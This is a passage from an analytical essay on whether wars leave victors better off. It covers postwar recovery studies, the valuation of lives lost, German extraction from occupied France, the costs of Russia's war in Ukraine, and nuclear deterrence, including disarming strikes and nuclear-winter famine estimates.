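In *The Costs of Major Wars* (1977), the political scientists A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler studied 32 cases of countries in the two world wars. For each case, they calculated the trend in output over the 19 years before the war, extended it 20 years forward and compared it with actual output. Winners were little affected. Losers fell far below their trend but then grew unusually fast and returned to it within 15 to 20 years, a recovery that Organski and Kugler called the phoenix factor.

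A country whose output returns to trend does not recover the output it lost on the way. Suppose a defeated country's output starts 20% below trend and closes the gap steadily over 18 years. By then it has lost 1.8 years of output, even though a comparison in the final year would show no loss.

The projected trend is also doubtful for the Second World War, because the 19 years before 1939 include the Great Depression. A deep slump would have lowered a country's projected trend and made its recovery look quicker.

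Organski and Kugler studied only developed countries and measured only total output. Total output is a sensible measure of a state's power, which was their main interest, but a poor measure of whether its people are better off. It includes tanks as well as bread, and it can return to trend even if millions of people have died.

Later studies support only part of their conclusion. The twelve-year recovery that Federle and colleagues found is broadly consistent with it. But Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *The Economic Consequences of War*, studied 135 conflicts in 115 countries over the past 75 years and found that output fell by 12% on average, with no recovery after a decade. Investment collapsed as banks cut lending. If the phoenix factor applied everywhere, output should have recovered substantially by then.

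In Federle and colleagues' data, war sites regain their efficiency within about five years, but after eight years they still have over 4% less machinery, buildings and other capital. Monteiro (2025), in *Discussion of "The Price of War"*, suggests that rebuilding can be so slow because war destroys the property that firms would have used to secure loans, and because inflation weakens the currency, which makes foreign loans and imported machines more expensive. The United States helped Western Europe and Japan with these problems after 1945, but many poorer countries have had no comparable help.

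Kellogg Insight, a magazine of Northwestern University's business school, reports that Benmelech and Monteiro found that war hurts the economies of all sides, whether they win or lose. The study includes civil wars, which caused larger losses than wars between states, so the finding supports the strong claim less than it seems to. The two sides in a civil war share one economy, so the winner inherits the damage. This gives rebels and governments a good reason to avoid civil war, but it doesn't apply to a country that can attack another and keep the fighting away from home.

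### What output leaves out

A country can keep up its output during a war and still end up worse off. If output stays the same while the government spends an extra 2% of it on the military for four years, the population has gone without goods and services worth 8% of a year's output. Longer working hours and drafting people into war work can even raise output while making life worse. Federle and colleagues accept that output and welfare can move in opposite directions during a war. They also found that countries fighting abroad lost some press freedom, though less than countries where the wars were fought.

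Their data also omit any land the winner gains. They use present-day borders, so a province that changed hands is always counted with the country that holds it today. The figures therefore measure damage within fixed areas and cannot show whether a conquest was worth that damage.

The largest omission is the value of the lives lost. Economists usually estimate this from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of death, or the extra wages they accept for small increases. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,320 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $13.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used that figure, about 160 times American output per person, for 2023. British road-safety appraisals use a little over £2 million, roughly 55 times British output per person. For comparisons between countries, Robinson, Hammitt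 and O'Keeffe (2019) recommended trying values of both 100 and 160 times average income.

If each life is valued at 100 years of average income, the death of 1% of a population is a loss equal to one year of national income. With the British and American values, the loss would be between about half a year and 1.6 years. That is more than most of the losses of output described above. In an average war as Federle and colleagues define it, casualties are 2% of the population. If one casualty in four dies, deaths might amount to 0.5% of the population, a loss equal to half a year of national income and nearly as large as the output lost over twelve years. Some of the dead would be foreign soldiers, however, so the war site would not bear all of this loss.

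Glick and Taylor put a much lower value on each life because they count only lost earnings. They assume that the death of 1% of the population lowers annual output by 1.33%. At their 5% discount rate, that loss is worth about 27% of one year's total income, or about 27 years of average income per life rather than 100. At 100 years per life, their estimate of human losses would be nearly four times as large.

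Neither method was designed to value mass death. The amount people would pay to avoid a tiny risk of death may not show how much they would value the survival of a tenth of their country's population. A government may also care much less about its soldiers' lives than the soldiers do. The higher valuation is appropriate for judging whether the people of a country gained from a war, but predicting what their rulers will do requires knowing how much those rulers care about the deaths.

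### A ruinous victory and two cheap campaigns

The Soviet Union probably lost more in winning the Second World War than any other victor in modern history. About 27 million Soviet citizens died, about 14% of the population. If each life is valued at 100 years of average income, those deaths alone equal about 14 years of national income. The country also lost much of the industry and housing in its western regions. It gained territory and control over most of eastern Europe, and it removed its most dangerous enemy. It is hard to argue that these gains left the Soviet people better off than peace would have.

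But after Germany invaded in June 1941, the Soviet Union, like France in 1914, could only fight or submit. Germany planned to starve, expel or enslave tens of millions of people in the conquered territory, so defeat would probably have been even worse than this victory. Germany was the side that needed to be deterred, and Soviet losses gave its government no reason to hold back, because it wanted the population gone.

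The United States and its allies lost far less when they drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. Fewer than 400 American service members died in the deployment, about 150 of them in battle. If each life is valued at 100 years of average income, those deaths equal less than two hours of American national income. The campaign cost the United States about $61 billion, around 1% of a year's output, and its allies paid roughly $54 billion of that.

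Kuwait was also on the winning side, but Iraqi forces occupied it for seven months and set fire to more than 600 of its oil wells as they left. Federle and colleagues therefore class Kuwait as a war site and the United States as a country fighting abroad. They also class Saudi Arabia and Israel as war sites, although both suffered much less damage than Kuwait, so the label alone doesn't show how badly a country was hit.

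The 1991 Gulf War's cost to the United States looks higher over a longer period. American aircraft patrolled parts of Iraq for the next twelve years, and the United States invaded in 2003 with many of the same disputes unresolved. Angell made a similar point about the military spending that followed Germany's victory in 1871. Even so, the 1991 war is a strong counterexample to the claim that modern war always ruins the winner. The United States had overwhelming superiority, fought far from home and pursued a limited aim.

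Israel attacked Iran in June 2025. Although Iranian missiles reached Israeli cities, only about thirty people died in Israel during the twelve days of fighting, compared with more than 1,000 in Iran. The United States joined the attack by bombing three Iranian nuclear sites and lost no one. Whether the campaign was worth Israel's losses depends largely on how long it delayed an Iranian nuclear weapon, and on whether Iran would have built one otherwise.

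Any assessment of the 2025 campaign also depends on what came later. The Middle East was at war again by the spring of 2026, when the economist Stephen Roach's *The Economics of War* discussed new research on the cost of conflict. If that war continued the quarrel of 2025, part of its cost belongs to the earlier campaign.

### The wars that governments avoid

All these studies examine wars that were fought. If governments avoid wars they expect to be ruinous, the wars they fight will be less destructive than the ones they avoid. Finding that many victors did well would then show only that governments sometimes choose their wars sensibly.

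The numerical example from earlier shows how large this effect could be. An attacker that holds half the resources and has a 70% chance of winning prefers the status quo if war would destroy more than about 29% of the total. Suppose the destructiveness of possible wars is spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and the attacker always judges it correctly. If bargaining fails, it will fight only when war would destroy less than about 29%. The wars that are fought will then destroy about 14% on average, compared with 50% for all possible wars. Every victor in the wars that are fought will have gained, although in half of all possible wars the attacker would end up worse off even if it were certain to win.

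Real governments judge less well than this. Most of those that went to war in 1914 expected less destruction than they got, and in 1941 Germany expected to defeat the Soviet Union within months. Because of such mistakes, the record includes some ruinous wars, and the bias is smaller than in the example. Governments can also mistakenly avoid wars that would have done them little damage, but nobody can count those.

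Federle and colleagues have price and population data for only 84 of the 225 cases in which a war between states reached a country's soil. Countries that were poor or in chaos were probably the least likely to keep usable statistics, and they may also have suffered the most, so the available data may understate the damage.

This problem makes the estimates a poor guide to wars that governments have been especially careful to avoid, though it does not undermine them as estimates of what past wars cost the countries that fought them. Forsberg's claim concerned all-out conventional war between great powers, and there has been none since 1945. The data therefore contain few cases comparable to such a war today. The closest are the two world wars, which predate the wealth and financial ties that she thought had made such a war unprofitable.

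## What victory is worth

A destructive war can still leave the winner better off if the prize is large enough. A victor may gain resources, remove a future threat, or achieve something with no market price, such as status or national unity. Resources are the easiest of these to measure, and Angell thought a conqueror could gain almost none from an industrial country, because the country's wealth depended on credit that conquest would destroy.

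### What Germany took from France

The political scientist Peter Liberman, in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), tested that view against five cases: Germany's occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg in the First World War, its occupation of western Europe in the Second, the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr and Rhineland, Japan's empire, and Soviet control of eastern Europe. He concluded that a ruthless invader can suppress resistance and make an industrial society work for it. He blamed a lack of ruthlessness for the occupations that paid badly, such as Germany's in Belgium in 1914–18, but that explanation can be tested only if ruthlessness is measured separately from the results.

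France under German occupation is his best case. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006), in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, cite his finding that France supplied about half of the income Germany extracted from western Europe, although Germany exploited the Netherlands, Belgium and Norway at higher rates. By their own figures, French payments came to almost 20% of the country's output in 1940, about 37% in both 1941 and 1942, 55% in 1943 and 28% in 1944. Adjusted for inflation, the total was 111% of France's 1939 output, compared with about 25% of a year's output for the indemnity of 1871.

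These percentages are rough. Official output figures miss the black market, so they overstate the payments as a share of the economy. But the payments leave out what German forces seized, including military equipment. Occhino and his co-authors quote an estimate that the occupied countries together gave Germany revenue equal to 40% of what it raised from its own taxpayers, and that France supplied 42% of this revenue.

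Germany got most of this money by charging France for the occupation. The armistice of June 1940 made France responsible for the cost of the occupying army, and Germany then set the charge at 20 million marks a day, far more than the army cost. It also fixed the exchange rate at 20 francs to the mark, which made French goods very cheap for German buyers. The Bank of France credited the francs to a German account, and Germany used them to buy French goods. The Vichy government raised about 30% of the money through taxes, borrowed 36% and covered the rest by creating new money.

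French officials co-operated because they expected a violent seizure if they refused. Germany also held about a million French prisoners of war as forced labourers. Because the French state collected the payments, Germany spent little on extraction. Germany avoided the choice Angell had described between confiscating property and gaining nothing by leaving most owners in place and taking its share through their government. The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor* quotes the study's conclusion that the payments were probably the "maximum degree of exploitation that is feasible when a state is left intact".

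None of this makes the invasion of France profitable. Liberman deliberately left out the cost of the fighting, foreign sanctions and the strategic value of territory, and he accepted that conquest is usually unprofitable once the fighting and other states' reactions are counted. In *Vassals can be good for you* (Times Higher Education, 1996), the historian Alex Danchev objected that this definition of profit was too narrow to be useful, since Germany's conquests united the coalition that destroyed it. The objection is fair if the question is whether to start a war, but Liberman's narrower finding still removes one of the main supports for the strong claim.

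In the earlier example, his estimate that an unwilling vassal is economically worth about half a committed ally means that an attacker with 50 of the 100 units could extract half the value of the other 50, for a total of 75 before destruction. Certain victory would then be worse than the status quo only if war destroyed more than a third of the total. The threshold was about 9% when the attacker could extract only a tenth.

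### Why a modern economy may be harder to exploit

Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, argues that Liberman's evidence comes from a kind of economy that no longer exists. The evidence may also overstate how easy exploitation was even then, because only conquered countries can be exploited, and a population that fights hard against invasion would probably resist occupation too. France fell in six weeks and then gave little trouble, but Britain might have been much harder to exploit if Germany had conquered it.

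The Soviet Union's control of eastern Europe is the only post-1945 case in Liberman's study, and Brooks thinks it is his weakest. Moscow took a great deal from East Germany just after the war. Later it paid heavily to keep its allies quiet, and a 1988 report put the subsidy at $17 billion a year. Liberman answers that eastern Europe's military spending outweighed the subsidies, but the loyalty of those armies was doubtful.

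Brooks's main argument is that a conqueror would struggle to profit from the richest countries even if the population did not resist. These countries now earn much of their income from skilled people and new products. A conqueror can ship machines home, but many are of little use without the workers trained to run them, and it can't relocate a whole workforce. Developing new products also requires investors to take risks, which they will avoid if they think the occupier may confiscate whatever succeeds. An occupier that answers to no local court or electorate cannot credibly promise not to.

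Skilled workers are also harder for an occupier to supervise. A guard can see whether a miner is digging, but not whether an engineer is thinking about the problem she has been given. The occupier therefore has to watch skilled workers more closely, and close control tends to make firms less inventive.

Production has also spread across borders. If a country makes only a car's transmission, an invader that captures the factory still has to buy the engine and body elsewhere or build plants to make them. Foreign customers will look for safer suppliers, and sanctions may cut the factory off. When companies develop a technology through research alliances across borders, an invader may capture only part of it and may destroy its own firms' partners in the process. Money can leave before an invader seizes it. When Iraqi forces reached Kuwait City's banks in 1990, the cash in the accounts had already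 been transferred abroad electronically.

This reasoning is convincing for a conqueror that hopes to profit from a prosperous economy for decades. It is less convincing for one that needs trucks and food for next year's campaign, as Germany did in 1941, since falling innovation would hardly matter over so short a time. It also doesn't apply to countries whose wealth comes from oil or minerals. Brooks limits his conclusion to the most advanced economies and admits that there are too few cases to test it. Even a factory worth little to its captor may be worth denying to a rival. An invader of Taiwan might be unable to run the island's chip plants without foreign machines and materials, but its enemies would lose the chips too.

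Brooks adds that companies can now buy what armies once had to take. By 1989 American parent companies owned a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations, and he thought this helped explain why the United States had no wish to conquer Canada. But a host government can withdraw its permission for foreign ownership. President Trump's demands for Greenland, where the United States already had a military base, also suggest that a state may still want to own territory it already has access to.

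### When the alternative is subjugation

The French payments also give a way to value security, because they show what defeat costs a country that its conqueror allows to survive. Occhino and colleagues estimate that paying them required France to consume 16% less for twenty years. Without discounting, that is a little over three years of consumption, or roughly two years of national output if consumption is about two thirds of output.

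By the last section's figures, a country that suffers an average war on its soil loses about 60% of a year's output, plus lives worth perhaps another half year of output. A government sure of repelling the invader could therefore do much better by fighting than by submitting. With only an even chance of success, the two choices would be roughly equal. This comparison is crude, partly because it leaves out the value of freedom and the people an occupier kills.

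It also uses one of the milder German occupations. In Poland, where Germany intended to destroy the nation, about a sixth of the population died. A country that expects such treatment has reason to fight even with terrible losses and a poor chance of winning.

The bargaining model shows why the strong claim fits an attacker better than a defender. Suppose each side holds 50, and conquest would leave the defender with 10. If the defender keeps its 50 but gains nothing from the attacker, resistance is better than submission unless war destroys more than 80% of what it has. If the attacker can extract half the value of what it conquers, even certain victory leaves it worse off once destruction passes a third. Between these two levels of destruction, attacking is a mistake even for a sure winner, but a successful defence is still better than submission.

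All this assumes that peace was tolerable for the attacker. Attackers often say that it was not, and that they are removing a danger before it grows. Sometimes they are right about the danger, but a preventive war has to remove it without creating a new one. Soviet control of eastern Europe kept Germany divided for more than forty years, but it also helped bring about NATO and an arms race that the Soviet Union could not afford. The victors of 1945 did much better in Germany and Japan. Neither country has threatened them since, probably because of the occupation and rebuilding as well as the victory itself.

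### Aims without a price

Some governments fight for things that money can't buy. North Vietnam's leaders wanted to unite the country under communist rule, and they did so in 1975. In 1995 Vietnam's government put the number of communist fighters killed at 1.1 million. On any ordinary valuation of those lives, reunification made the Vietnamese poorer for a generation or more, which supports the strong claim that war leaves even the winner worse off. Hanoi's leaders evidently thought the result was worth it, and the economic loss doesn't show that they were mistaken about their own aims.

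A government's willingness to fight for an aim is not enough to show how much the aim is worth. If fighting proved that victory was worth the losses, every war would be rational and the strong claim could never be true of anyone. We need other evidence, such as what the government gave up for the same aim in peacetime, or whether it kept fighting after it learned how large the losses really were. North Vietnam fought on for years after its losses had become enormous, but this is evidence of how much its leaders valued unity, and its conscripts might have valued unity less and their lives more.

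Status is harder to assess because a war can destroy it as well as win it. A government that attacks to look strong will look weak if the campaign goes badly, so the expected gain from fighting for status depends more on the chance of victory than the expected gain from fighting for a coalfield.

### Taking a little land without a large war

An attacker can also try to take territory without having to fight a war for it. Dan Altman's *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017) counts 112 cases between 1918 and 2016 in which a state seized territory and left its opponent to decide whether to fight for it, and only 13 in which an open threat made a state hand territory over. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), also by Altman, shows that attempts to conquer whole countries became rare after the Second World War, while attempts to take small areas remained common. Attackers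 increasingly chose places with few inhabitants and no garrison, which their opponents were less likely to fight for.

The destructiveness of war helps this kind of attacker because it can make accepting a small theft better than fighting over it. Suppose each side holds 50 and has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of the total and leave the rest to the winner. Each expects 40 from war, so neither has a reason to start one. But if one side quietly takes 8, the other still has 42, which is more than it expects from fighting. If war would destroy half of everything, each side expects only 25 from it, and the attacker could take as much as 24 while still leaving its victim better off not fighting.

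A state may still fight for a worthless place, because letting one seizure pass may invite another. Argentina took the Falkland Islands from a small force of British marines in April 1982, apparently expecting Britain to accept the loss. Britain sent a fleet, and 255 British and 649 Argentine servicemen died over islands with about 1,800 inhabitants. Pakistani troops occupied Indian mountain posts near Kargil in 1999, but India counterattacked and they had to withdraw. China had more success against Vietnam in 1988. It took Johnson South Reef in a short clash that killed 64 Vietnamese, and still holds it.

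States may still want land but be unwilling to fight a large war for it. On Altman's evidence, this explanation fits the decline of large wars at least as well as the idea that states no longer want land. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 was far bigger than the typical seizure, with about two million inhabitants and Ukrainian bases there, but it took only weeks and was almost bloodless.

### Russia's war in Ukraine

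Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022 seems to have begun as an attempt to do the same to a whole country. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, concluded from captured plans and interviews that Moscow expected to win control in about ten days and to annex Ukraine by August. If that forecast had been right, the attack could have left Russia better off. It would have gained a country of about 40 million people, while losing a few thousand lives and facing some sanctions.

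The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, estimated in January 2026 that Russia had suffered nearly 1.2 million casualties in the war in Ukraine, including as many as 325,000 dead. It put Ukraine's casualties at 500,000 to 600,000, including 100,000 to 140,000 dead. These numbers are uncertain because neither government publishes full figures. CSIS also estimated that Russia then held about a fifth of Ukraine. Russia had taken roughly 12% of the country since February 2022, and it or its proxies had held the rest of the occupied land since 2014.

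Most of the fighting has taken place in Ukraine, and the economic damage has followed the pattern described in the last section. Ukraine's output fell by almost 29% in 2022, while Russia's fell by a little over 1%. The World Bank and its partners estimate that rebuilding Ukraine will cost more than $500 billion. Russia's economy was officially about 8% larger in 2025 than in 2021, but part of that growth came from producing weapons that the war then destroyed. Russia's military spending rose from about 4% of output before the invasion to 7.1% in 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Its central bank raised its main interest rate to 21% in late 2024 to control inflation, and growth slowed to about 1% in 2025.

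We can compare some of these costs with the value of the land. If 325,000 Russians have died and each life is worth 100 years of average income, the deaths equal about 22% of one year's national income. Extra military spending, averaging 2.5% of output over four years, adds 10%. Western governments have also frozen about $300 billion of Russia's reserves, roughly 15% of a year's output, though a settlement might return some of it. Together these losses come to almost half of one year's income, not counting lost trade, emigration or care for the wounded.

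Before the invasion, Ukraine's output was only about 11% of Russia's. If the land taken since 2022 produced 12% of Ukraine's output and were undamaged, it would add about 1.3% to Russia's annual output. At a 5% discount rate, receiving that income for ever would be worth about 26% of one year's Russian output, or 13% if Russia could extract only half. The real value is lower because much of the land is in ruins. Even if Moscow valued a soldier's life at only ten years of average income, the war's total cost would be about 27% of one year's output. The conquered land contains coal, farmland and Europe's largest nuclear power station, but resources alone are very unlikely to justify the war.

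For the war to be rational for Moscow, most of the gain must therefore lie in security or in aims that can't be valued in money. The security argument requires the Kremlin to have believed that Ukraine was becoming a Western military base and that only force could prevent it. NATO had promised Ukraine eventual membership in 2008, but it had set no date and there was no sign of one in early 2022. The invasion also led Finland and Sweden to join NATO, which more than doubled Russia's land border with the alliance. The security argument works only if the war keeps Ukraine out of NATO and if that matters more to Russia than NATO's expansion to Finland and Sweden.

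Invading would be rational for Russia only if it also had no acceptable settlement available. Reuters reported in September 2022 that Vladimir Putin's envoy had obtained a provisional Ukrainian promise to stay out of NATO around the time of the invasion, and that Putin rejected it. The Kremlin denied the report. If it is accurate, his aims went well beyond keeping Ukraine out of NATO. Putin had argued in a July 2021 essay that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and a ruler who believes that may value control of Ukraine far more than any economic gain from it. He may also gain from a war while other Russians bear the losses, but none of this would make the war worthwhile for the Russian population.

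Whether to continue is a separate decision, and only future losses and gains should count, because Russia cannot recover its dead by stopping. By CSIS's estimates, Russia suffered about 415,000 casualties in 2025 and took less than 1% of Ukraine, or roughly 85 casualties for each square kilometre taken. Continuing at that rate makes sense only if Moscow expects something much larger, such as the collapse of Ukraine's army, an end to Western aid or a settlement that hands over land Russian troops have not reached. If none of these happens, Russia could keep everything it has captured and still be worse off than if it had never invaded.

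Ukraine's decision to fight is easier to defend. Its losses are larger than Russia's in proportion to its population, and no likely outcome would leave it as well off as uninterrupted peace would have. But Russia had removed that option. Ukraine could only resist or accept rule by a government that denied it was a separate nation, and Ukrainians soon learned from reports of killings and torture in towns such as Bucha what occupation could mean.

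## Nuclear war, where even an unanswered attack might ruin the attacker

In most of the wars described so far, a country could keep its people safe by beating the enemy's army before it reached them. Nuclear weapons have largely removed that protection, so they provide the best case for the strong claim. The usual argument assumes that the victim can strike back, but some climate scientists argue that smoke from the victim's burning cities could ruin the attacker's harvests even without retaliation.

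### Why victory no longer protects the victor

Shortly after the Second World War, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer described the atomic bomb as a weapon for aggressors, in which surprise and terror were essential. In *Implications for Military Policy*, the strategist Bernard Brodie (1946) replied that this was true only if the attacker did not have to fear retaliation. An attacker that did would gain little by destroying its enemy's cities a few hours or days before it lost its own. It might evacuate its people as it attacked, but it could not move its factories. Even a victor would suffer far more physical destruction than Germany had by 1945, and Brodie thought no victory, even one guaranteed in advance, would be worth that.

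Brodie's version of the strong claim depends on the threat of retaliation. He expected the bomb to encourage aggression wherever a state could use it without much retaliation, so he wanted the United States above all to make sure it could retaliate after an attack, which strategists now call a second-strike capability. He thought a good chance of retaliation, or the attacker's belief in one, would be enough to deter an attack. But he didn't think the bomb made war impossible. Revulsion against war had probably never been stronger than in the 1930s, and dictators who expected easy victories went to war anyway.

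The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of his 1966 book, that the bomb mattered less for how many people it could kill than for when it could kill them. By August 1945 Japan was defenceless, and the United States could have exterminated its population without nuclear weapons, but it had to win first. In the First World War, neither side could do decisive harm to the other's civilians until it had beaten the other's army, so a government sure of winning could also be fairly sure that its people would be safe. Missiles and bombers can reach cities without defeating the army first, so a country that is losing, or has already lost, can still destroy the victor's cities.

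In Federle and colleagues' data, the country that started a war was much less likely to have the fighting on its own soil. In a nuclear exchange, both countries would be struck on their own soil. They might also have no time to stop, because a nuclear war could do most of its damage in hours. A government that finds a conventional war too destructive can open negotiations after a month or a year, though governments often fail to do so.

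The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, distinguished two senses of winning a war. A country can end up better off than it was before the war, or better off than if it had made the concessions needed to avoid it. Britain and France were not better off after the Second World War than before it, but they won in the second sense because Nazi domination would have been worse than their losses. Jervis argued that no country could win an all-out nuclear war in either sense.

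Jervis criticised American officials for using a different test, which was whether one country would come out of a war better off than the other. In 1968 Harold Brown, then secretary of the air force, suggested that the Soviet Union might not be deterred if it could recover from a nuclear war several times faster than the United States. A secret White House memorandum of 1972 called for enough weapons to leave the United States in "discernibly better shape" than its enemy. Jervis objected that such comparisons leave out what the war was about, since a country can end a war in better shape than its enemy and still wish it had given way.

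### What a disarming strike would have to achieve

All this assumes that the victim's weapons survive. Schelling compared nuclear powers to two gunfighters who can each kill the other, though the faster one may survive. If one side could destroy the other's weapons before they were launched, it would have a reason to attack by surprise.

Suppose a country has 400 warheads in separate places, and an attacker has a 98% chance of destroying each one. On average, 8 warheads survive. If the strikes succeed or fail independently, the chance that none survives is 0.98 to the power of 400, or about 0.03%. The chance that no more than two survive is only 1.3%. To have even a 50% chance of destroying all 400, the attacker would need a success rate of more than 99.8% against each.

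If eight 100-kiloton warheads, each about seven times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, hit eight large cities, they might kill three million people, or nearly 1% of the American population. If each life is valued at 100 years of average income, the deaths alone would equal almost a year of national income. The destruction of the cities would add much more to the loss. By comparison, the land Russia has taken from Ukraine since 2022 might be worth at most 26% of a year's Russian output.

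But three million deaths are far fewer than the Soviet Union suffered in the Second World War, and a government that expected to be destroyed if it waited might accept the risk. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's former national security adviser, thought much less would deter real leaders. He wrote in 1969 that they would recognise a decision that brought one hydrogen bomb onto one of their cities as a catastrophic blunder.

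The calculation changes if warheads are grouped so that they are destroyed together. Suppose the 400 warheads are on five submarines at sea, with 80 on each, and the attacker has a 98% chance of sinking each submarine. An average of 8 warheads still survive, but the attacker now has a 90% chance of destroying them all. The attacker might also have a 10% chance of killing everyone who could order retaliation, or of cutting their communications, in which case the surviving warheads might never be launched.

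| The victim's 400 warheads | Average number able to retaliate | Chance of no retaliation | Likely retaliation otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 400 separate places | 8 | 0.03% | 3 to 14 warheads |
| On five submarines | 8 | 90% | 80 warheads |
| In 400 separate places, with a 10% chance that nobody can order retaliation | 7.2 | 10% | 3 to 14 warheads |

A fault common to all the attacker's missiles, or one patrol area that its sensors miss, could also leave dozens of targets intact. The victim might also detect the attack and launch all its weapons before the first warhead lands. The attacker can't rehearse a full disarming strike on a real enemy, so it would have to guess how likely these failures are.

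Even the 90% chance of success in the submarine example might not justify an attack. If retaliation by 80 warheads would cost the attacker ten years of national income, success would have to be worth more than about one year of income to outweigh the risk.

### Have better sensors made retaliation less certain?

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that disarming strikes are becoming more feasible. Nuclear powers have protected their weapons by hardening them, for example in concrete silos, and by hiding them on submarines and mobile launchers. They argue that more accurate missiles have made hardening less effective and that better remote sensing has made hidden weapons easier to find.

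They estimate that an American submarine-launched warhead had a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and an 80% chance in 2017. If successive shots are independent, two of the 2017 warheads would have a 96% chance of destroying the silo and three would have a 99% chance. The 98% in the earlier example is therefore plausible for a target whose location is known, but finding all the targets is harder.

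Lieber and Press also use this argument to explain why nuclear powers still compete for military advantage, which those powers would have little reason to do if retaliation were always certain. They conclude that the United States should improve its ability to destroy enemy weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal. These policies might help if a war came, but they would also give a rival reason to build more weapons or to fire early in a crisis.

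Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *Correspondence*, replied that the article offered no valid technical basis for thinking American missile submarines were vulnerable. This is a serious gap in the case against American deterrence, but their objection has little bearing on smaller or less modern forces such as North Korea's. Other critics, whom *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes as an optimistic school, think even a vulnerable arsenal deters because a small chance of retaliation is enough. Brodie thought much the same, though he required a "good chance" of retaliation.

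Artificial intelligence could help an attacker by sorting through satellite images and other sensor data faster than people can. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, a commentary from June 2026, lists what a disarming strike would require. The attacker must know where every submarine is and destroy them all within minutes. Silos are easy to find but take almost a direct hit to destroy. The mobile launchers that Russia and China use are easy to destroy once found but very hard to track. A good missile defence would give the attacker some room for error.

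AI would probably help an attacker most in finding mobile launchers. The forum post *AI and ISR* suggests that radar satellites could almost continuously watch most of the areas where these launchers are likely to operate. But if an attacker has a 99% chance of locating each of 100 launchers, and the chances are independent, it has only a 37% chance of locating them all. The defender can also use tunnels, decoys and jamming. If the attacker relies on one image-recognition system, a type of decoy that fools it in one place may work everywhere.

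Submarines remain a bigger obstacle to a first strike, because radar hardly penetrates seawater. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, the researcher Nikita Lalwani said a first strike would be suicidal as long as both powers could still inflict unacceptable damage afterwards. To destroy an entire arsenal, an attacker would have to locate every weapon, including those at sea. No public evidence suggests that any country can do this to the United States or Russia, with or without AI.

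A government may still fear that a rival can attack it without facing retaliation, and that fear is itself dangerous. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states more confident in their second-strike capabilities are less likely to adopt AI in ways that could make a war escalate at machine speed.

### Could the smoke ruin an attacker that nobody hits?

In 2012 the climate scientists Alan Robock and Owen Brian Toon argued that a nuclear attack could be suicidal even without retaliation. They called this self-assured destruction, a play on the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War. Nuclear explosions over cities would start huge fires, and the hottest could lift soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. There it would block sunlight around the world for years, and crops would fail in the attacker's country as well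 as the victim's.

In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated the resulting famines. They ran a climate model with different amounts of soot, used the results to calculate yields of major crops and fish, and worked out how many people each country could feed. Four of their six scenarios appear below. The first three are wars between India and Pakistan, and the last is a war between the United States, Russia and their allies.

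| Warheads and explosive power of each | Soot in the stratosphere | Killed directly | Without food two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 million tonnes | 52 million | 926 million |
| 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

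Three or four years after the largest war, the world's crops would provide about 90% fewer calories. The death estimates assume that international trade in food stops. People could save many lives by sharing food and eating crops now fed to animals, especially after a smaller war. The third scenario also uses more warheads than the roughly 350 that India and Pakistan have between them.

The main dispute is over how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled the fires from 100 warheads, basing the burning area on a suburb of Atlanta. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but only 0.2 million tonnes rose high enough to last, compared with the 5 million tonnes in the smallest scenario above. They concluded that such a war would probably not cool the world much. Robock, Toon and a colleague answered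 that a suburb contains much less to burn than a dense South Asian city, and that the simulation covered only the first 40 minutes of fires that might burn for hours. The Los Alamos group then ran the model with more fuel and still found far less soot at high altitude.

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an expert committee's review of the science requested by Congress, did no modelling of its own and did not estimate the cooling or deaths from any particular war. It agreed that soot could stay in the stratosphere for years, whereas rain and other processes remove it fairly quickly lower down. But it found large uncertainties about what would burn in a modern city, how much soot the fires would release and how high the smoke would rise. These uncertainties compound, because an error about the fuel affects the estimates of soot, temperature, harvests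 and deaths.

The National Academies committee thought many earlier studies had assumed wars that were too large. It assumed that countries would use only half of their stockpiles, and proposed that modellers study exchanges of 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads, along with a single detonation. Its largest war therefore has fewer than half as many warheads as Xia and colleagues' war between the United States and Russia. The committee also called for different research groups to model the same scenarios and compare the results. Until someone does this, the figure of 5 billion deaths is better read as an estimate of what would happen if that much soot reached the stratosphere than as a forecast of a likely war.

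This uncertainty weakens self-assured destruction as a deterrent but does not remove it. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that burning its enemy's cities would cause a famine that killed half its own people. If it values each life at 100 years of average income, the expected loss is ten years of national income. A government that dismissed the risk would not be deterred by it, even if Robock and Toon were right.

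The attacker's choice of targets may matter more. The smoke comes mostly from burning cities, but an attacker trying to prevent retaliation would aim at silos, submarines, air bases and command posts. Many silos are in open country with little to burn. Some naval bases and command centres are near large cities, so the strike would still start urban fires, but probably far fewer than an attack on the cities. Self-assured destruction is therefore a good reason not to destroy a country's population, but it is a weaker reason not to attack its weapons.

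### Threats that leave something to chance

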